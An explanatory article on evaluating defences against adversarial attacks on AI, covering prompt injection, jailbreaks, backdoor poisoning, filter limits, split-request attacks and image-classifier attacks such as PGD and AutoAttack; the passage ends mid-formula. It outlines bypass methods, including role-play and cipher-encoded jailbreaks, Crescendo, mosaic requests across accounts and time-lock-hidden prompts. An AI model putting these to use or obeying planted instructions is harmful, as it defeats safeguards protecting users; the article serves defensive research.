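# Why defences against adversarial attacks on AI are hard to evaluate

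## Adversarial attacks, defences and what a test can show

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on AI systems that learn from data, and of the defences against those attacks. The attacks exploit the learning itself, rather than a mistake in a program as ordinary hacking does. A model picks up statistical patterns from its training data, and an attacker who can probe those patterns can build an input that makes the model go wrong. Researchers showed this for spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to do it to neural networks, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of the field from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

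In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that other researchers soon found most published defences to be incorrect, largely because defences are difficult to test. Researchers still publish defences that reportedly stop almost every attack tried against them. How far to trust these results depends on which attacks the researchers tried and how those attacks relate to the ones they did not try.

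### Kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. In well-known cases, a vision system classified an altered stop sign as a speed-limit sign, though a human driver would still have seen a stop sign.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, face two kinds of attack that use words. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to produce output its developer meant to prevent. For example, a user who has been refused bomb-making instructions might ask again, telling the model to play a character in a story. In a prompt injection, the user is often the victim. The attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's intent. For example, an assistant with access to someone's inbox might open a malicious email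 and follow its instructions to forward private mail to the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker never interacts with the model directly. The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

Other attacks change the model itself, either during training or after its release. Poisoning means corrupting the training data to change a model's behaviour. For example, an attacker might slip pictures with a small white square in the corner into a training set, all with the same false label. The trained model then behaves normally except when a picture contains the square, in which case it gives the false label. Researchers call behaviour that depends on such a trigger a backdoor. If a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine what the model does), anyone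 can download them and train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. An attacker can use fine-tuning to remove the model's tendency to refuse requests.

Privacy attacks extract information from a model without changing its behaviour. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a patient's record uses a hospital model's answers to work out whether that record was in the training data. If the hospital trained the model only on people with a certain disease, learning that the record was included reveals the patient's diagnosis.

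No single defence could stop all of these people, so each one needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of security is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. The attacker's level of access matters a great deal. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output would change with each small change to the input. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, though some services also return the probabilities behind an answer. In both cases, security researchers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This assumption, called Kerckhoffs' principle, still allows the defender to keep a secret key, provided the key is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying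 the system.

### Kinds of defence

The simplest defence is an instruction in the prompt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to attend to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. A more expensive defence is to generate hostile inputs, pair them with the right responses and train the model on the result. For image classifiers, this has held up better than most defences, though it usually makes them somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures.

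Filters leave the main model unchanged and use a separate model to read the inputs, the outputs or both, and block whatever it classes as unsafe. Hidden checks rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel, for example, instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the detector does not repeat the key, it has presumably followed instructions in the text instead, so the system rejects the text.

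Each of these defences depends on a model responding as its developer hoped. Other defences depend on this much less, or not at all, because ordinary program code outside the model limits what an AI agent (a model with tools such as a browser or an email account) is allowed to do, whatever text the model produces. For example, the code might block email to any address that appeared only in a stranger's message. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) lists CaMeL, FIDES and Progent among the systems of this type.

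A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a defined set can succeed. Randomised smoothing, the best-known method for images, classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and takes the most common answer. For many pictures, a proof then shows that no change to the picture below a certain size can alter that answer. The proof does not cover larger changes or other kinds of change.

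### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack goals that a judge (a person, rule or model) counts as achieved within a stated number of attempts per goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, because the rate counts goals and not attacks. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 forbidden requests ten times. If 30 requests succeed once each, the ASR is 30%, although only 3% of the attempts worked.

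Now write *A* for the set of all attacks that the threat model permits, and *s(a)* for the success rate of attack *a* against the defended system. A defender who expects a capable attacker cares about the worst case, which is the maximum over the whole set:

$$S^{*} = \max_{a \in A} s(a)$$

No tester can run everything in *A*. The tester runs some smaller set *T*, and, sampling error aside, the highest rate found there obeys

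$$\max_{a \in T} s(a) \le S^{*}$$

So the test gives a lower bound on the worst case. Adding another attack to *T* can raise this bound but never lower it. A certificate gives an upper bound on *S\** for the attacks it covers.

If three attacks on a defence have success rates of 1%, 4% and 2%, its author can truthfully write that no attack in the test exceeded 4%. But these results show only that the worst case is at least 4%. If an untried attack that is equally permitted would succeed 90% of the time, the worst case was already at least 90% when the author ran the test. Averages understate the worst case even more. The mean of the three results is about 2.3%, and even the mean of all four is only about 24%, which is the expected success rate of an attacker who picks one of the four methods at random.

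A tester can get a better bound from the same three attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) advised running many attacks and scoring each image by the attack that does best on it. In the example, an attacker who tries all three attacks achieves 7% if they succeed on different goals, but the figure stays at 4% if they succeed on the same goals, and both figures are far below 90%.

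The inequality makes attack and defence asymmetric. A defender makes a claim about every member of *A*, and a critic needs only one member to refute it. A single lucky prompt doesn't refute a claim that the success rate stays under 5%, but an attack that succeeds 90% of the time does. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because it is achieved only if no attack works. A test can therefore only break the defence or fail to break it, and Nasr and colleagues add that a failure is informative only if the tester tried as hard as possible.

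Testing on more random inputs does little to reveal a system's worst-case behaviour. Evaluators estimate average performance by taking the mean over a few hundred or a few thousand random inputs. According to Carlini and colleagues, if a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it directly. Evaluators therefore have to search for the worst case too, and a weak search can miss failures that a better one would find.

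In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack finds. A defence can score well either because it has few adversarial examples or because it has many that the attack cannot find. One image defence they studied, the High-level Guided Denoiser, classified 75% of images correctly under its original evaluation but none under their stronger attack.

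A low attack success rate can mislead even when the tester has adapted the attack to the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports preliminary success rates against one defence of 4.2% before the attack was adapted to it and 2.6% afterwards. An attacker can still use the original attack, so if the difference is more than noise, 4.2% remains the better estimate of the worst case, and the adapted attack was not a very good one.

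The maximum is arguably too harsh a standard for a defence whose stated aim is to stop casual misuse. Most people who attack a chatbot are not experts with a week to spend on it, and Nasr and colleagues grant that filters they defeated are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. But a claim to stop casual misuse is a claim about a smaller set *A*, and it needs its own test. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a related view, that layers of imperfect protection may lower the chance of failure enough. They reply that rare successes matter more as models become more capable, and that complicated systems whose details are kept secret are hard for anyone to test.

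### Three complaints about published defences

Critics complain that published defences are narrow in scope, that their efficacy is untested, and that there is no standard attack for comparing them. In the notation above, these complaints are about how small *A* is, how weak *T* is, and whether any two defences were tested with the same *T*.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defences, describes a cycle in which each defence targets a specific attack, a different attack gets round it, and a new defence targets that one. Broad names for threats help to hide how narrow these defences are. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) objects that both defences and benchmarks treat prompt injection as one uniform threat, when its security properties also depend on what the user has authorised and on the system around the model. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), which catalogues attacks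 from the research literature, sorts jailbreaks into 316 types and prompt injections into 47, so a defence that stops a few types of jailbreak cannot be said to stop jailbreaks in general.

Defences get limited testing in several parts of the field. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that only a small fraction had been tested against recent attacks. Researchers usually test defences for language models on a static attack set, a fixed collection of attacks written before the defence existed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets it held. The only one that didn't leak used ordinary program code to check the model's output. It had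 no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but that zero is a lower bound on what other attackers could achieve, because the test used only one attacker.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap. Fixed attacks had low success rates against some defences, but adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against a particular defence, succeeded up to 50% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones a "vulnerable subset" of 40. The larger re-test by Nasr and colleagues also suggests that adaptive attacks are more successful, as they got past twelve defences, with success rates above 90% on most of them.

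Image classifiers have a standard attack. *RobustBench* (2020) runs AutoAttack, an ensemble of strong attacks, on every defence and ranks the results. Language models have no equivalent, and Vassilev and colleagues describe results across the field as "routinely incomparable". Rando and colleagues attribute the difference to the problem itself. In the classic image problem, the attacker may change each pixel by only a small amount, such as 8/255 of its range, and succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong label. Someone attacking a language model may type anything, and succeeds if somebody considers the output harmful.

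These faults aggravate one another. Narrow scope makes weak testing look adequate. An author who equates the threat with a short list of known injections can run the whole list and report an attack success rate near zero, which is accurate only for that list. Narrow scope also makes a standard attack harder to devise, because no single test is fair to two defences if their threat models allow the attacker different things. Weak testing hides the narrow scope, since nobody learns where a defence stops working until someone attacks it there. It also hinders the development of a standard attack, which would have to draw on methods that have beaten real defences.

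Finally, without a standard attack, there is no minimum that a test has to meet. Suppose attacks from an old list of prompts succeed 2% of the time against one defence, while an expert who spent a week attacking another succeeds 10% of the time. The first defence looks five times better but may be far worse, and a reader can't tell from the two figures alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, likewise notes that results are sensitive to how much effort the tester allows the attacker, because the attacker needs only one success. Authors who allow more effort will therefore tend to publish worse-looking results.

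## Stating what a defence covers and what it leaves out

A tester can't search the set *A* of permitted attacks until someone has defined it. The claim "robust to jailbreaks" doesn't define the set, so the defence's developer can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope.

### A template for a defence claim

A testable claim states the asset (what the defence protects), the attacker's access and knowledge, the permitted inputs, the attempt budget and the success criterion. The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) lists four things that an attacker of a generative model may want: to disrupt the service, to make it work against its purpose, to extract private information, or to get output that its owner restricts. A defence against one of these may do nothing about the others. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model itself, documents that the model reads, or only the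 queries. Even attackers who can only send queries have different levels of access, because some services let users adjust the randomness of the answers.

The claim also needs a limit on lost utility, since a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe and useless.

Rando and colleagues discuss a common claim that newer models are "demonstrably harder to attack than their predecessors". The table shows a testable version of this claim, with invented numbers.

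| Element | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Asset | Refusal of 200 listed requests for help with fraud |
| Access | The public chat service, without weights or output probabilities |
| Knowledge | The attacker has read a full description of both models' safeguards |
| Permitted inputs | Text in any language, up to 20 messages per conversation |
| Attempt budget | 500 conversations per request on each model |
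| Success criterion | Two fraud investigators agree that the answer gives usable help |
| Utility | The newer model refuses at most 1% of 5,000 ordinary questions |
| Result | The newer model's ASR is at least 10 percentage points lower |

A tester can refute the rewritten claim by running the attacks and finding a smaller difference. Readers can also see what it omits, such as images and attackers who use several accounts. Rando and colleagues (2025) accepted that newer models may resist the average attack better, but saw hardly any improvement against the best attacks. The original wording doesn't distinguish between average and best attacks. The rewritten claim is about a fairly determined attacker, so someone worried about casual misuse would choose a smaller budget.

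The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has released its own template for developers who test safeguards against misuse. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* justifies the template on the grounds that clear problem statements have sped up progress in many other parts of machine learning. UK AISI also hopes developers will present their results to outsiders in a more standard way.

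### Why this is harder for language models

For image classifiers, the task itself suggests a limit on the inputs. If someone replaces a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is correct. Researchers therefore needed to ensure that the right answer stayed the same, and they capped the change to each pixel as a workable substitute for "still looks like a cat". They knew that real attackers could do other things. But a classifier that fails under tiny changes is not secure, so the restricted problem was a necessary test, and it let researchers compare their results.

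A jailbreak has no original input to stay close to. If a model should never explain how to build a bomb, it shouldn't do so in reply to any prompt. Rando and colleagues conclude that no comparable limit on the prompt makes sense.

The success criterion is also unclear, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Even people have trouble applying the word. A non-expert who reads bomb-making instructions, for example, can't easily tell whether they would work. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects to defining bad output by human values, which "seem to be a moving target". Success is easier to check for prompt injection. If the attacker wants an assistant to send an email, the tester can check whether it sent one, although the attacker may still write anything in the web page that the assistant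 reads.

There is also no universal standard for which attacks are valid, according to Rando and colleagues. Suppose a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the user already had it. This would be a valid attack if every prompt that produces harmful output counts as one. To exclude it, a rule has to specify what the attacker must gain.

Rando and colleagues argue that it is difficult to define what a language model must never produce, because the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including a series of answers to innocent questions. They are responding to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers. Some researchers think so because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas a classifier has to recognise guacamole in some pictures but never in a picture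 of a cat.

### What narrow defences miss

A perplexity filter is a good example of a defence with a narrow scope. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity filter blocks requests with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model rates the text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Automated searches for jailbreaks often produce a string of gibberish to add to the request. Gibberish has a high perplexity, so a filter with a suitable threshold blocks it. But a request to play a character in a story reads like ordinary prose and passes. NIST notes that attackers can also make low perplexity one of the goals of the search.

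Defences that check one message at a time have trouble with attacks that develop over a conversation. In the Crescendo attack, the attacker begins with questions that seem harmless and moves towards the forbidden request over several turns. Researchers first did this by hand and then had another language model run the whole exchange.

A defence may also leave out some languages and encodings. Safety training covers less ground than the rest of a model's training, so a model may understand a request in a less common language, Morse code or a simple cipher without having learned to refuse requests in that form. Separate filters can have the same weakness. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts through two small filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them in plain text and 88% after a Caesar cipher, which moves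 each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. ShieldGemma let through 79% and then 92%. These figures count prompts that got past the filter, but a successful attack also needs a model that can decode the prompt and is willing to answer it. A larger filter might also have decoded the prompts.

A text-only filter can't detect words inside a picture. Separate protection for each kind of input may not be enough either, because researchers have built attacks that alter several kinds at once. NIST concludes that defences designed to handle changes to only one kind of input are unlikely to be robust.

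The next table shows which threats each type of defence could stop. "Yes" means that the defence has access to the relevant evidence, though it may still miss many attacks. The column on split requests covers an attacker who divides a harmful task into harmless parts and sends them from different accounts.

| Defence | Gibberish suffix | Fluent jailbreak | Request in a cipher | Split request | Instructions planted in a web page |
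|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Yes | No | Sometimes | No | Not if they are fluent |
| Classifier on each prompt | Yes | Yes | If it can decode the cipher | No | If it also reads the page |
| Classifier on each answer | Yes | Yes | If the answer is in plain text | No | If it also checks the agent's actions |
| Monitor of each account's history | Yes | Yes | If it can decode the cipher | No | If the history includes the page |
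| Program code that limits an agent's actions | No | No | No | No | Yes, for the actions it limits |

### Splitting a request into harmless parts

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls split requests "mosaic prompts". Its example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of the program's functions have ordinary uses, so a user can ask for each one in a new conversation and then assemble them. An output filter could judge every answer correctly and still not stop this, because each answer is permissible on its own. The attacker must know how the parts fit together, which rules out some users, although the model may explain that too.

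*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) describes a separate threat model, in which an attacker succeeds by gathering enough information over many answers, whether or not any single answer breaks a rule. Ordinary jailbreak tests examine one answer at a time, so they can't detect this.

An attacker can automate the splitting. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents. An automatic decomposer, which saw only the task and its setting, split each task into three to nine subtasks, with an average of six. To check that the subtasks looked benign, the researchers ran three guard models on each subtask separately, without the rest of the task.

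A service can respond by looking at everything a user has asked. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), split requests were much harder to detect than ordinary jailbreaks, but a monitor that tracked each user's queries did consistently better than one that classified each exchange separately.

The attacker's next move is to open more accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, which is also a good model of how to specify a claim fully. The attacker may word and order the requests freely, retry after a block, and use new accounts that the service can't link to the old ones. An attack succeeds when the attacker has received every part of the task. The defence may block at most 1% of legitimate requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated requests. If a tenth of legitimate requests were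 for those parts, the defence could block up to 0.55% of legitimate traffic, or about one request in 180.

The central argument is a comparison between two situations. In one, three strangers each ask for one part of a harmful task. In the other, one person uses three accounts to ask for all three parts. The service receives the same requests in the same order from the same accounts, so a monitor that relies on this information must treat both cases the same way. Blocking the requests would be unfair to the strangers, but allowing them would help the attacker. Understanding the requests better wouldn't help, because the cases differ in who combines the answers afterwards.

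A monitor can still do fairly well if the attacker never retries and legitimate users mostly return under recognisable accounts, since a new account is then a warning sign. Retries remove this advantage by showing the attacker what gets through. Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 tasks and 11,393 legitimate requests for the same parts. Each defence either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many legitimate users. On families of tasks that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded within two. These results apply to a service that has only its own record of requests and accounts. A service that verifies identities, makes new accounts costly or controls how people use the answers has other ways to stop the attack.

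### Theoretical limits on filtering

Several proofs set limits on what any filter can do. Their assumptions matter a great deal, because the conclusions are easy to overstate.

Glukhov and colleagues began with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. No filter can therefore correctly judge every program that a model might read or write. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. But they point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

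Their other proof deals with filters that read only the model's output. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user knows. Any innocent-looking answer might then be a forbidden answer in code. To block every forbidden answer, coded or not, a filter has to block everything, and the only other consistent policy is to block nothing. Even a filter that permits just two answers, such as "yes" and "no", leaks information, because the user can ask for a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions. The proof doesn't cover a filter that also reads the prompt, since such a filter might detect the user's description of a code.

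Filters on prompts face a different obstacle, which comes from the fact that they are usually much smaller than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, an earlier version of the paper with the cipher tests, used a time-lock puzzle. This is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a long computation. In the standard design, the solver has to work out

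$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

by starting from *r* and squaring *t* times in a row. Cryptographers assume that extra computers don't speed this up, because each step needs the result of the last. The person who made the puzzle knows the two prime numbers whose product is *n*, and this knowledge gives a shortcut. An attacker can therefore lock up a harmful request quickly. A model with time for *t* squarings can open it, and a filter with much less time can't.

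A filter could block anything that resembles a puzzle, so the attacker also has to disguise it. When a language model writes a sentence, it uses random numbers to choose among the likely next words. The attacker generates an innocent prompt in this way but uses the puzzle in place of the random numbers. The prompt looks ordinary because the puzzle looks random. The target model recovers the puzzle from the words, solves it and carries out the hidden request.

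The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide one, and that the filter runs much faster than the model. It also only shows that *some* model would respond to such prompts. The model in the proof has a special routine for finding and solving the puzzles, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. But they argue that a filter built without access to a model's internals would have to work for every possible model, and that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. This is a good argument against expecting a guarantee from such a filter, but it doesn't show how often a filter will fail on a particular chatbot. Quanta Magazine went further than the theorem when it reported that the results should hold for "any filter-based alignment system".

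Ball and colleagues also proved that output filters can fail even when they have more computing power than the model, but the proof applies only when the harm itself is difficult to recognise. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of customers. They grant that an output filter is easy to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise, so the theorem has little bearing on an answer that is plainly a recipe for explosives.

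*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Let *f(x)* be a score for how unsafe the response to prompt *x* would be, and call *x* safe if the score is below a threshold *τ*. The wrapper *D* leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites. If prompts form a connected space, the safe region has an edge where *f(x) = τ*. Because *D* is continuous and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it must also leave prompts on this edge unchanged. Those prompts score exactly *τ*, so they are not safe. So no wrapper of this kind can make every prompt safe.

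The proof is correct, and a computer has checked it, but it guarantees only that some prompt will be exactly at the threshold. Proving that some prompts remain above it requires a further condition on how steeply the score rises. More importantly, the theorem covers only continuous defences, and a filter that refuses some prompts isn't continuous, because it can pass one prompt and reject another that is almost identical. Bhatt and colleagues exclude such filters from their result, along with output filters and safety training, so the theorem doesn't apply to most of the defences in the table above.

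### What NIST concludes about mitigations

NIST describes the design of mitigations as "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process", because for many tasks no known learning algorithm is provably secure. It also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack.

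The taxonomy also lists more practical problems. Attackers can target a detector as well as the model behind it, and the two may fail on the same inputs. Shared failures make stacking weak defences less effective. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks.

Some mitigations also make the system worse for legitimate users. Paraphrasing each prompt before it reaches the model can reduce performance, and capping queries restricts these users as well as attackers. NIST recommends plotting robustness and accuracy together. If one defence is more robust and another leaves the model more accurate, the choice between them depends on the application.

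NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could do, and that results go out of date as new attacks appear. It says that researchers who propose a mitigation should also try to break it, but that evaluations of new mitigations are less rigorous because this is often slow and difficult. Since no current mitigation fully protects against prompt injection, NIST suggests that designers assume some attacks will succeed and restrict what a compromised model can do, for example by giving different models different permissions.

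### When a narrow defence is worth having

A defence doesn't have to stop every attacker to be useful. NIST makes this point about testing, noting that closing off many routes can make an attack take more effort than most would-be attackers are able or willing to put in. A perplexity filter, for instance, blocks the gibberish suffixes that automated searches tend to produce, so the attacker has to write something fluent or run a more demanding search.

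Narrow problems are also useful for research. Rando and colleagues recommend that work aimed at scientific understanding focus on formal, well-defined problems, as image researchers did with small pixel changes. For example, researchers could study jailbreaks in which the attacker adds only a prefix of fixed length. Real attackers wouldn't keep to that limit, but researchers would all be working on the same problem, and a defence that failed there would be very unlikely to stop attackers with more freedom. Rando and colleagues still see value in attacks on loosely defined targets when the potential harm is clear and immediate.

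Both arguments depend on the author stating the limits. A company that reads that a filter blocks gibberish suffixes and refuses fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts knows that it needs another defence against fluent jailbreaks. It may not look for one if it reads instead that the filter stops jailbreaks.

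## Testing image classifiers, where a standard attack exists

Researchers who attack image classifiers chose early to focus on a narrow problem, in which the attacker may change each pixel only slightly. By 2020 they also had an attack that anyone could run unchanged on a new defence. Its design draws heavily on the defences that researchers had broken by then.

### Projected gradient descent

Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. Each pixel consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The usual threat model lets the attacker change each number by at most 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255, because they rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1.

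Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches within this limit for a picture that the classifier mislabels. It uses the loss, a measure of how badly the classifier is doing. This is usually cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 90% and 2.3 when *p* is 10%. PGD adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the model's weights to lower it.

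Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the usual test. Each step of the attack is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, *L* the loss and *α* the step size. In practice the attacker does the following:

1. Add a small random change to the original picture, within the limit.
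2. Compute the gradient, which shows for each colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by *α* in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that is now more than 8 away from the original back to the limit. This is the projection, written Π.
5. Compute a new gradient and repeat.

Suppose a pixel's red value is 100 and the attacker may change it by up to 8, so it must stay between 92 and 108. The random start puts it at 103, and the step size is 2. If raising the value keeps raising the loss, the attack moves it to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts to 108.

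The number of steps in an attack affects the result. Mądry and colleagues tested a classifier they had trained on attacked pictures with the correct labels, a defence called adversarial training. It classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. A single large step cut this to 56.1%, seven PGD steps to 50.0% and 20 steps to 45.8%. A tester who took only the single step would have overstated the classifier's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

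Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual pictures and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, so a classifier that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. The conjecture was reasonable for the networks they studied, but a defence can also stop PGD by making the gradients useless.

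### Defences that hid the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients.

Some defences had no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer that the mercury has or hasn't passed. A small change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker can't use the gradient to work out how to alter the image. Athalye and his co-authors ran the defence normally to get its answer, but substituted a smooth function when they computed the gradient. Accuracy under attack fell from the reported 50% to 0%.

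Other defences used randomness. One resized each picture by a random amount and added a random border, so a gradient computed for one size and border could be wrong for the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack that covered many random choices as "computationally impossible". But averaging the gradient over such choices reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

A defence can also put a long computation in front of the classifier. PixelDefend, for example, runs a neural network repeatedly to clean up the picture. The gradient tends to shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control when an attacker traces it back through so many stages. An attack that used an approximate gradient instead reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%.

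The new attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The two defences that didn't hide their gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

The study also lists signs that a defence is hiding its gradients. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack works better, something is wrong with the white-box attack. An attack with no limit on the size of the change could replace the whole picture, so it should always succeed. If it doesn't, the tester needs a better attack.

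### The 2020 re-test

Researchers responded to these findings by testing their defences more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from leading conferences, using only known techniques. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) reports that three of the thirteen papers had made no real attempt at an adaptive attack, and that the other ten had tried but used attacks that were too weak.

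One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs survive, so the loss changes abruptly. Its designers intended this to deprive attackers of a gradient, and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture at each step. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves by itself.

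Another defence, The Odds are Odd, tries to detect attacked pictures. It adds random noise to a picture and rejects it if the classifier's scores shift in an unusual way. This catches PGD easily because PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary picture from another class and searched for an altered picture with the same scores, averaging over the noise. The Odds are Odd reported detecting 71.4% of attacks, but the defence detected none of these.

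The failures worried Carlini because they were so familiar. Some papers had wrongly argued, at length, that their defences did more than hide gradients. He offers several explanations. Attacking a defence well is difficult, and with 50 to 100 defences submitted to each major conference, some will go to reviewers who aren't experts in attacking them. Authors also have little reason to try hard, because someone who breaks their own defence after six months' work has nothing to publish. A standard attack gives reviewers a test they can ask every author to run, though it can't make anyone a better attacker.

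### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a test called AutoAttack. Croce and Hein had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could overestimate how robust their defences were, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that worked without fine-tuning for each defence. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds.

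| Attack | Access | Method | Budget per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | White-box | Raises the loss on the correct label | 100 steps |
| Targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss | White-box | Pushes the picture towards each of nine wrong labels | 900 steps |
| Targeted FAB | White-box | Looks for the smallest change that gives each of nine wrong labels | 900 steps |
| Square Attack | Black-box, with scores | Tries random changes and keeps those that help | 5,000 queries |

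Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. With ordinary PGD, the result depends heavily on the step size, and the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so a longer run may add very little. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 16/255, the full width of the permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves it if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check, unless it halved the step size at that check. After each reduction, it returns to the best picture found so far. The user chooses only the number of steps, and AutoAttack fixes even that. On 32 of 43 models, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six ordinary versions of PGD.

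The other improvement is a new loss. A classifier gives each label a score, called a logit, and picks the label with the highest. It turns the logits into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

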